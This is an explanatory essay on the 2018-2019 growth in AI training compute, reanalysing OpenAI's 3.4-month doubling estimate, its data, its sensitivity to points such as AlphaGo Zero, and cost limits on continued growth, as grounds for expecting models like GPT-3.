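# Training-compute trends of 2018 and 2019 as a reason to expect larger language models

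## What training compute is and how a growth trend becomes a forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In May 2018, the AI laboratory OpenAI reported in *AI and compute* that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. Two years later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Someone who had read the 2018 analysis might have expected a model like GPT-3. Whether they would have had good grounds to do so depends on what the trend measured and what else had to be true.

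### Models, parameters and tokens

A modern AI model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and "a larger model" usually means one with more parameters. Training sets their values. A computer runs a batch of examples through the model, compares the outputs with the right answers, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch.

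A language model learns to predict text. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). Nobody has to write out the right answers for this kind of training, because the text already contains them. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. The dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens.

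### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Because training runs involve so many operations, OpenAI used a larger unit in 2018, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI likened the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time.

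The count usually covers only the final training run, leaving out abandoned attempts, smaller experiments and the computing used to run the finished model for its users. It also differs from the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data center. OpenAI chose compute per model because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

For a language model there is a handy rule:

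training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the parameter multiplies a number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the number that the parameter multiplied. The second result is needed to correct earlier parts of the model. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four more.

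Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, give the two numbers that the rule requires. The model has about 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens in training:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine that managed exactly one petaflop per second would have needed ten years.

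The rule is an approximation that ignores attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in the models they compared. The rule is still close for much larger training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. In some designs each token passes through only part of the model, and the rule then counts only the active parameters.

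A forecast of compute does not by itself predict model size, because compute in the rule depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In Brown and colleagues' table of training runs, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, two language models of the late 2010s, have 355 million parameters each. But RoBERTa-Large was trained on eight times as many tokens, and so took eight times the compute, about 49 petaflop/s-days against 6. A laboratory with ten times the compute can train a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text, train a model of the same size on ten times the text, or do something in between.

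### The main events, 2012 to 2020

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the image classifier now known as AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters. OpenAI estimated that training it took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or about eight minutes on that imaginary one-petaflop machine. In October 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself for up to 40 days (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). OpenAI's analysis ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, neither of which works with language.

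The analysis appeared on May 16, 2018. The first GPT followed in June. It had trained for a month on eight graphics chips (GPUs), using what OpenAI estimated was 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute. GPT-2 came in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT. Other laboratories then built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion.

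### From a doubling time to a projection

A doubling time is the time that a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. To get the growth over a year, divide twelve months by the doubling time and raise two to that power. For 3.4 months this means about 3.5 doublings a year, or growth of 11.5 times. The differences between doubling times look modest at first and then become enormous:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | In 2 years | In 5 years |
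|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 133 times | about 205,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 5.7 times |

The 24-month row uses the usual doubling time for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. Rounding the growth rate changes the forecast too. OpenAI also described its trend as "roughly a factor of 10 each year", which gives 100,000-fold growth over five years, about half of what a 3.4-month doubling time gives.

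Some researchers write the same rates as orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, per year. In Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a doubling time of 5.7 months appears beside a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The research group Epoch AI states its figure for the largest language models since 2020 in all three ways: 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. These are one claim in three notations. (Dividing 3.6 by the doubling time in months gives the orders of magnitude.)

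A forecast applies a growth rate to a starting amount, called the anchor. For example, the anchor could be the first GPT, from June 2018, which used 0.96 petaflop/s-days of training compute. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it doubles about 6.8 times in the 23 months to May 2020, which multiplies the anchor by 109. The projection is about 104 petaflop/s-days.

A different anchor from the same field gives a very different projection. Google published a neural translation system in September 2016, and OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days. The 44 months from then to May 2020 allow nearly 13 doublings, which gives a projection of about 620,000 petaflop/s-days. That is about 6,000 times the previous projection, with the same growth rate and target month. GPT-3 actually used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which falls between the two, so anyone free to pick an anchor afterwards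 could make the trend appear to have predicted far too little compute or far too much.

The two anchors also carry different assumptions. OpenAI's trend described the largest training runs of their time, so its most natural anchor is a run that used more compute than any publicly known run before it. GPT used far less compute than the record at the time. Projecting from GPT with a 3.4-month doubling time therefore assumes that training compute for language models would grow as fast as the record had, despite starting far below it.

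### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a runner's diary shows that her weekly distance has doubled every year. This is an input trend, because it tracks how much training she does. We can use it to guess how far she will run each week next year, provided her body can handle the increase. To guess her marathon time, we would also need a performance trend, which is a measured relation between weekly distance and marathon times.

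OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time measures past growth in training compute. OpenAI calls compute "one input to AI progress", alongside data and better algorithms. It describes the link between compute and performance only in general terms, saying that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many current domains.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported how loss, a score for how badly a language model predicts the next token, changes across models of many sizes. Given enough training text, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. They also found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, provided that the laboratory divides its compute well between a larger model and more training. If compute grows 11.5 times in a year, this relationship predicts that loss would fall by about 11.5%. That figure measures only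 next-token prediction, so we can't infer from it what the new model could do that the older one could not.

### When a reason for a forecast is checkable

Nobody can score a forecast whose words fit almost any outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give an example in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). In 1951 American intelligence analysts judged a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. A forecast also needs a date. Econlib (2015) quotes Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*: "Obviously, a forecast without a time frame is absurd". The forecasting site Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require questions to specify units and times. They also include a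 test, credited to Tetlock, that a genuine clairvoyant should be able to give a definite answer.

A reason for a forecast is checkable if it comes with a quantity, a date and a result that would count against it. OpenAI's advice to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities" fails the clairvoyant's test because it has no date and no measure of "far outside". By contrast, the growth rate, combined with a starting point and a target month, gives an amount of compute that anyone can compare with the training runs laboratories have described by then.

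Deciding whether a result counts against the projection takes some judgment, because OpenAI aimed to get its individual estimates right only to within a factor of two or three. If the projection for a given month is 620,000 petaflop/s-days, a largest known run of 300,000 is within that margin, but a largest known run of 6,000 would mean that the trend or the anchor is wrong.

An outcome can count against a probabilistic forecast without refuting it. Tetlock and Gardner describe a prediction market that put a 75% probability on the US Supreme Court striking down Obamacare, the 2010 health care law. When the court upheld the law, a journalist declared the forecast wrong, although it had implied a 25% chance of that outcome. Likewise, someone who in 2018 gave the compute trend a 60% chance of lasting two more years could have had good reasons even if the trend then slowed.

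### Four premises

"Compute in the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months, so expect far larger and more capable language models" runs several claims together. Spelled out, the inference has four premises, and each could fail while the others held:

1. The growth was real. The systems on OpenAI's chart show how record runs in general were growing, and the rate is not an accident of which systems the analysts picked or how they estimated them.
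2. Somebody could pay for more of it. Growth of 11.5 times a year soon outruns any fall in the price of computing, so the bills rise, and the trend lasts only as long as a laboratory can meet them.
3. It would reach language models. Game-playing programs could have gone on setting the records while language models stayed small.
4. More computation would mean more ability. Without this premise, the first three lead only to a language model that is more expensive to train.

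## How OpenAI arrived at a 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's claim that the largest training runs were growing about tenfold a year is based on 15 AI systems from 2012 to 2017. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote the 2018 analysis, estimated each system's training compute from what its developers had disclosed and fitted a line to the estimates. The first premise therefore depends on how good those estimates were and how Amodei and Hernandez chose the systems.

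### Two ways to estimate a training run

For most of the systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations. They took the number of add-multiplies (one multiplication plus one addition) that the model performs on a single example. They multiplied it by six, as in the rule for language models, and by the number of examples that the model processed in training. But with an image classifier we can't start from the number of parameters, because the model applies the same parameters to many patches of a picture. AlexNet, with its 60 million parameters, performs about 750 million add-multiplies per image. Training took it through a set of 1.2 million images 90 times:

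1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion add-multiplies × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

When a paper described the model too vaguely for this, they worked from chip time: the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of training and the utilization. Utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip really achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors, based on OpenAI's own experience. AlexNet's developers reported five to six days of training on two GPUs, each with a rated speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second:

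2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI's published figures, which include some rounding along the way, are 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.0058 by chip time. The post's appendix has both estimates for four more systems:

| System | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images, 2012) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation, 2014) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
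| VGG (images, 2014) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech, 2015) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (images, 2016) | 22 | 31 |

The two estimates for each system differ by at most a factor of about 1.5, which is better than the factor of two to three OpenAI was aiming for. The table makes the chip-time method look slightly more accurate than it is, because OpenAI assumed 50% utilization for DeepSpeech2. At the usual 33%, the chip-time estimate would have been 0.16, about half the estimate from counting. Amodei was the first author of the DeepSpeech2 paper, so he presumably knew the real utilization. For most of the other systems, he and Hernandez could only check their estimates with the authors.

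The weakest estimate in the appendix is 79 petaflop/s-days for Google's translation system. The chip-time calculation gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days for the version in Google's paper. The version that Google put into service trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but went through it once instead of ten times, so its training took 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI multiplied the smaller figure by the geometric mean of that range, the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32. The true figure could be three times higher or lower because of this step alone.

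### How a system got onto the chart

OpenAI included a result only if it was relatively well known, it had used a lot of compute for its time, and its developers had disclosed enough to estimate that compute. OpenAI set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

The rule kept some important work off the chart. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of OpenAI's post with the chart and methods, lists six notable results that needed only modest compute. One is the Transformer from June 2017, the design behind GPT and its successors. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about as much as Seq2Seq three years earlier and roughly a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used four months later.

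DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, seems not to fit the trend on the chart. It used about 0.000027 petaflop/s-days in 2013, a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used more than a year earlier. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* includes a remark by the journalist Dave Gershgorn that DQN's position was the most interesting thing about the chart. That position also affects the slope, because a very low point near the start of a rising line makes the line steeper.

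AlexNet did not set a record for training compute. Epoch AI's table of training runs includes SB-LM, a 2007 language model that used 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 processors, about three times AlexNet's total. AlexNet made GPUs popular, which is a good reason to begin a history there, but it means OpenAI's trend line starts somewhat below the real maximum.

What counts as "training one model" also varies somewhat between systems. AlexNet's compute was used to train one network on existing photographs. In Neural Architecture Search, a program designs networks, trains them and learns which designs work, and OpenAI's estimate for it adds up the training of 12,800 networks. OpenAI's total for AlphaGo Zero includes the games that supplied its training examples. Counting all of this compute is defensible because in each case it was used to get one result, but part of the rise from 2012 to 2017 comes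 from including new kinds of work in the total.

### The fit and the four eras

On a chart whose vertical axis goes up in factors of ten, growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to their points, and the post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. A day later, the research group AI Impacts copied that wording in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), along with the chart's caption, which gives the fitted value as 3.43 months. OpenAI later changed 3.5 to 3.4, which looks like a corrected rounding. The change raises the growth rate from 10.8 to 11.5 times a year. OpenAI also changed the Moore's law doubling time it used for comparison from 18 months to two years, which lowered the growth expected over the period from 12-fold to sevenfold. It reported that training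 compute had grown 300,000-fold.

OpenAI divided the history of training compute into four eras. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs and 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were faster than before, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

Training runs then reached a point where adding chips helped little. Researchers usually train on many chips by giving each one different examples and pooling the resulting corrections to the parameters, but beyond some number of examples, adding more hardly improves the correction. In 2016 and 2017 researchers got around this by making very large batches of examples usable and by using architecture search, which can train thousands of networks in parallel. AlphaGo Zero relied on another method, expert iteration, in which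 a program searches for good moves, trains on what the search found, and then searches again with the improved network. Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

The eras both weaken and support the premise. Each phase of growth had its own cause, and in the middle one the cause was already running out when others took over, so nothing guaranteed a constant rate. But the hardware figures confirm that compute grew enormously. AlexNet took about 11 GPU-days. Neural Architecture Search, four years later, took 22,400 GPU-days on chips with 2.7 times the rated speed. Unless utilization collapsed in between, compute increased more than five thousand times. Even Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who told Synced that the analysis was "totally backwards", accepted that researchers had more computing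 power, though he objected to reading anything else into the chart.

### Half a century of earlier data

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all of OpenAI, published an addendum that took the data back to 1959. It added ten older papers, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute in these results doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. The two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest dried up, left little mark on the older trend. (The data cover only systems that learn, though. Expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules and drew much of the investment in those years, are missing.)

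OpenAI aimed for these older estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, because many papers gave few details about the computers used. Errors of that size have little effect on the doubling time over such a long period. Doubling every two years for 53 years multiplies compute by about 100 million. If the estimate at one end of the trend is wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time becomes about 1.8 or 2.3 years instead of two. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21 months using 19 systems from 1952 to 2010.

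The addendum makes the break around 2012 hard to doubt. But the break leaves forecasters with less evidence to work with, because the fast trend had a record of less than six years in 2018, compared with more than fifty for the slow one. Sastry and his co-authors thought it difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone and called themselves "very uncertain" about future compute use, although they saw reasons for the growth to continue.

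### How far the slope moves

A short trend is much more sensitive to individual points than a long one. The simplest way to see this is to ignore the fitted line and compute the doubling time from two systems. Ryan Carey, a researcher who discussed the trend in a guest post for AI Impacts, put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days (Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives the number in a footnote). That is about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058, or 18.3 doublings. The two systems appeared just under 61 months apart, which gives one doubling every 3.3 months. Other final points give other answers:

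| From AlexNet (September 2012) to | Increase | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system (September 2016) | 14,000 times | 3.5 months | 11 times |
| Xception (October 2016) | 860 times | 4.9 months | 5.4 times |
| Neural Architecture Search (November 2016) | 5,300 times | 4.0 months | 8 times |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 320,000 times | 3.3 months | 12 times |
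| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 630,000 times | 4.8 months | 5.7 times |

Xception is an image classifier, like AlexNet, so that row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and it gives about half the annual growth that OpenAI reported. The last row wasn't available in 2018. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute, which lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 months to 4.8.

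Errors in the individual estimates change the doubling time less than one might expect. If OpenAI's estimate was three times too low for AlexNet and three times too high for AlphaGo Zero, the worst case within its stated accuracy, the doubling time would be 4.0 months. If both errors were reversed, it would be 2.8 months. Replacing AlphaGo Zero with Xception as the final point changes the doubling time more than the first pair of errors does.

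A line fitted to all the points should be steadier than a line through two of them. Published numbers are available for 12 of the 15 systems, 11 from worked calculations in OpenAI's appendix and one, AlphaGo Zero, from Carey. An ordinary least-squares fit to these 12 gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's value for the full set. The doubling time rises to 3.6 months without DQN, 3.7 without AlphaGo Zero, and 4.2 without either. At 4.2 months, compute grows about 7 times a year instead of nearly 13. DQN lowers the early part of the line and AlphaGo Zero raises the late part, so together they make it steeper. It is a concern that AlphaGo Zero has this much influence on the fit but no worked calculation in the appendix.

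### A refit with twice the data

The best check on the 2018 result comes from Sevilla and colleagues, who collected their own data and refitted the trend over the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017. Using 31 systems, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. A paper could qualify without heavy computation if, for example, it had more than 1,000 citations or clearly advanced the state of the art, although they did remove a few systems with exceptionally low compute.

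A different rule and twice as many systems lead to almost the same central estimate as OpenAI's 3.4 months. The two samples overlap, so the agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

The uncertainty around that estimate is large. Sevilla and colleagues measured it with a bootstrap. They drew systems at random from their own list, allowing repeats, multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to mimic estimation error, and fitted the line again. In 95% of 1,000 repetitions, the doubling time fell between 2.8 and 6.2 months. Doubling every 2.8 months means growth of almost 20 times a year, or about 2.8 million times over five years. Doubling every 6.2 months means growth of less than four times a year, or about 800 times over five years.

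The fit's R² was 0.48, so publication date accounts for about half of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. The rest is the spread between systems published at around the same time, whose compute often differed by a factor of a hundred or more. With a spread this wide, the slope fitted to a small sample can change considerably depending on which systems are included.

### Selecting on high compute

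OpenAI deliberately looked for systems that had used a lot of compute. This raises the fitted line without changing its slope if analysts always pick, say, the top tenth of systems and the spread between large and small runs stays the same. The slope gets steeper if the spread widens over time or the analysts become stricter. OpenAI's chart shows some sign of increasing strictness, since it includes DQN but omits the later Transformer.

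The record for training compute can also rise when typical training compute doesn't, because a record can't go down. If each new system were a throw of a die, the highest throw so far might climb from 3 to 5 to 6, and it would climb faster if more people were throwing. AI research expanded quickly in the 2010s, so the largest known run would have grown somewhat even if the typical run had not. This effect can't explain an increase of several hundred thousand times, but it can make the trend steeper.

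In 2024, Epoch AI calculated growth rates from a much larger database, using only models released between 2010 and June 2020. Training compute for notable models in general grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. For frontier models, those among the ten largest at their release, it grew by a factor of 6.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 5.9 to 8.0. Selecting only the models that used the most compute therefore more than doubles the annual growth factor.

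The systems trained with the most compute are the right ones to measure for predicting how large the largest language models might get, and a forecast from the average would have been too low. But there are very few of these systems, and some are odd. Sevilla and colleagues therefore advise against fitting trend lines to record runs, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result.

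DeepMind's Go programs are the obvious case. Epoch AI singles out two, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and found that they "single-handedly warp the trend" for frontier models, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Only AlphaGo Zero was on OpenAI's chart, but AlphaZero, a close relative, stood next to it at the very end of the line, where a high point has the most leverage. When Sevilla and colleagues took the seven largest-scale systems out of their sample of 31, several Go programs among them, the doubling time for the remaining 24 lengthened from 3.7 to 4.5 months. (They went on to propose that such systems follow a separate trend.)

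Most of the compute in the two programs that Epoch AI singled out went into simulating games. Epoch AI's table of training runs lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times below the 1.6 × 10^23 that Carey's figure implies. Epoch AI doesn't explain the number there, but leaving out the simulated games would lower it. AlphaGo Zero is the most influential point on the chart, and its position depends heavily on what counts as training. With the lower figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months instead of 3.3.

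A reader in 2018 could safely have believed that the largest runs were growing several-fold a year. Every version of the calculation gives at least that rate, and even the slow end of the refit's 95% interval is far above Moore's law, at 1.4 times a year. "About tenfold" a year was a reasonable central guess, though probably somewhat high because of the Go programs. The data were not precise enough to support the second digit in "3.4 months". Projected two years ahead, to May 2020, the refit's interval gives an increase of between 15 and 380 times, without considering whether anyone would pay for runs that large.

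## How long the growth could be paid for

The second premise is that somebody could pay for continued growth. According to estimates Ryan Carey used in 2018, the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew only 1.2 to 1.8 times a year, so budgets had to rise six- to ninefold a year to keep up with the trend. In May 2018 OpenAI explained why it thought spending could keep rising, and two months later Carey calculated how long it could do so.

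### OpenAI's case for more growth

OpenAI believed the hardware used for the largest training runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, a small sum for a large technology company. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they could move some of those chips to training or justify buying more. The world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

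OpenAI also expected better chips and more parallel computing to help sustain the growth. Many startups were designing chips for AI, and some promised substantially more operations per watt within a year or two. Researchers could combine their methods for using many chips at once, for example by training each network in an architecture search on many chips.

OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spends a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But with compute doubling every 3.4 months and prices falling at the rates Carey used, the hardware bill for a single training run would grow 200,000-fold, from $5 million to that entire trillion, in 5.4 to 6.5 years.

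OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. It concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is a weak claim, because someone who gave the trend a 30% chance of continuing could agree with it, and OpenAI didn't say how long "the short term" was. OpenAI also wrote that the trend could last "several more years" if there was enough economic incentive, but it didn't estimate what a much larger training run might earn.

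### What a training run costs

"The cost of training" can mean several different amounts. Carey's footnotes contain four for AlphaGo Zero, then the largest known run:

| Kind of cost | What it covers | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase | Buying the machines, which remain usable afterwards | Up to $35 million |
| Cloud list price | Renting the chips for the final run at the public rate | $35 million |
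| Internal cost | What the final run costs a company that owns the chips | About $3 million |
| Whole experiment | Internal cost of the computing, including earlier trial runs | $3 million to $10 million |

The two $35 million figures match by coincidence. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave the figure for buying the machines, which DeepMind's other projects also used. That purchase figure is several times higher than the single-digit millions of dollars in OpenAI's post.

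The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates the cost of training the program at Google's public cloud prices. In a three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. At about 211 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, finishing in that time takes 1,595 machines with four TPUs each. At $6.50 an hour per TPU, the run costs about $3 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network with twice as many layers, which raises the estimate to $35 million.

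But "a TPU" could mean a single chip or a four-chip unit. According to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, the $6.50 price was for a four-chip unit. If the four TPUs in each DeepMind machine were single chips, the 40-day run would have cost about $9 million at list price.

Carey assumed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of the cloud price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found a much smaller gap. They added the cost of electricity to the value that chips lose during a run, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. For frontier models, the cloud price averaged only about twice this amortized cost. Half of $9 million is $4.5 million, so Carey's estimate of $3 million for the final run may be roughly right even if both steps behind it were inaccurate.

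Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware costs 10 to 100 times as much as the amortized cost of a run. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, they estimate $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the amortized run. The purchase price determines who can start such a project, while the amortized cost is closer to what a company gives up by doing one more run. None of the four figures for AlphaGo Zero includes salaries. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total in the four later projects for which Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs.

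### Carey's calculation, corrected

Carey started from a cost of $10 million for the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment. A doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had first published, means that compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years. For the price of computation he took a range, because it had fallen tenfold every four years over the past quarter century but only tenfold every 12 years more recently. (The later estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a doubling of GPU price-performance every 2.5 years, means tenfold in about eight years and falls inside this range.)

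He then set two upper limits on spending for one experiment. A company might spend $20 billion, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, given the precedents of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

To get the growth in cost, we count how many tenfold increases in compute happen in a year and subtract the tenfold falls in price:

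1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 tenfold increases in cost a year, or one every 1.05 years

1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 tenfold increases in cost a year, or one every 1.28 years

Carey's footnote has 1.13 and 1.39 years instead. He seems to have used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The two are nearly equal because both are close to one, so the slip is easy to miss and does little damage:

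| Who pays | Rise in cost from $10 million | Carey's limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, up to $20 billion | 2,000 times | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| The US government, up to $200 billion | 20,000 times | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| The government, with new hardware that makes computing 1,000 times cheaper | 20 million times | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

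Carey summarized his results as 3.5 to 10 years. The correction lowers the upper end to about 9.3 years but doesn't change the lower end, because he had already rounded it down.

The date when a company would reach its limit depends more on the starting date than on the slip. Carey wrote as if the count began in July 2018, but his $10 million is the cost of a system announced in October 2017. If the count begins then, a company would reach its limit between April 2021 and January 2022.

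Errors in the dollar amounts have little effect. If AlphaGo Zero cost ten times more or less than Carey thought, the limits move by only 1.05 to 1.28 years. The growth rate matters much more. Sevilla and colleagues later found a range of doubling times for the same period, and at the slow end of that range, 6.2 months, the company's money would last 6.6 to 9.9 years.

### Why the limit is not a forecast

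Carey called his figures upper bounds and said the trend could stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected. These bounds are very generous, since a company at the limit would be spending its entire research budget on one experiment. The government figure is generous too, because the Manhattan Project's cost of nearly 1% of GDP was spread over three years.

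Whether anyone would spend that much depends on what they expect to get for it. Lennart Heim, an AI computing researcher, told Fortune (2024) that "the capabilities need to be quite good" to justify spending 1% of GDP on one training run.

Under a lower ceiling, with no laboratory willing to spend more than $1 billion on an experiment, the trend would end 2.1 to 2.6 years after AlphaGo Zero, between late 2019 and May 2020. To be on the trend when GPT-3 appeared, a laboratory would have had to spend between $1.0 billion and $2.8 billion. The trend could therefore end before GPT-3, even though Carey's bound allowed it to continue for another year or more.

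Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a much bolder prediction than the hedged one in OpenAI's post. Carey quotes him telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue "for the next 5 years" on proven hardware technology. After five years of growth from AlphaGo Zero, an experiment would cost between about $80 billion and $550 billion. Carey thought private organizations would have dropped out by then.

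Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, doubted that companies would go anywhere near that far. In July 2019 he cited OpenAI's analysis at a conference and said that "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year" (VentureBeat, 2019). He thought companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment. In an interview quoted that December (Fudzilla, 2019), he said an experiment might now cost seven figures but would never reach nine or ten, because "nobody can afford that".

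Pesenti's remarks are better evidence of what companies were willing to pay than a share of GDP is, because he knew the budget of one of the few companies that could afford such runs. But he was describing what seemed worthwhile in 2019, and "never nine figures" was a strong claim about companies that could raise far more if large models started to make money. Carey's ceilings weren't fixed either, since he assumed an economy much like that of 2018. Epoch AI now puts the world's yearly capital spending on AI computing at hundreds of billions of dollars. At the 2018 rate of growth, though, even a ceiling ten times higher would extend the trend by little more than a year.

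### What language models cost in 2019 and early 2020

Language models were nowhere near these amounts. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated what it would cost to rent the hardware for several well-known models. They took the chips and training times that the developers had disclosed and applied two prices. The lower one was for chips that the cloud company can take back at any moment, and the higher one was for chips available on demand. Other researchers and journalists soon published more estimates:

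| Model | Estimated cost of one run | Source and price |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 110 million parameters | $3,751 to $12,571 | Strubell and colleagues, GPUs, both prices |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | $12,902 to $43,008 | Strubell and colleagues, TPUs, both prices |
| Grover, 1.5 billion | $25,000 | Schwartz and colleagues, TPUs, lower price |
| XLNet, about the size of BERT-Large | $61,440 | Synced, TPUs, on-demand price |
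| T5, 11 billion | Well above $1.3 million | Sharir and colleagues, list price |

The Grover figure comes from *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which argues that researchers should report and reward efficiency. Grover is a model that writes and detects fake news. Its developers paid $0.30 an hour for each TPU core, which matches the rate for chips that Google could take back. The same run would have cost more than three times as much at the on-demand rate.

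Schwartz and colleagues also repeated an estimate from a tweet that XLNet cost up to $250,000 to train. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) had already explained the error. The tweet's author had counted $8 an hour for each of 512 chips, but that price covered a device with four chips. The correct total was $61,440, or half that if the developers had meant cores when they wrote "chips". *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) still gives the wrong figure, $245,000.

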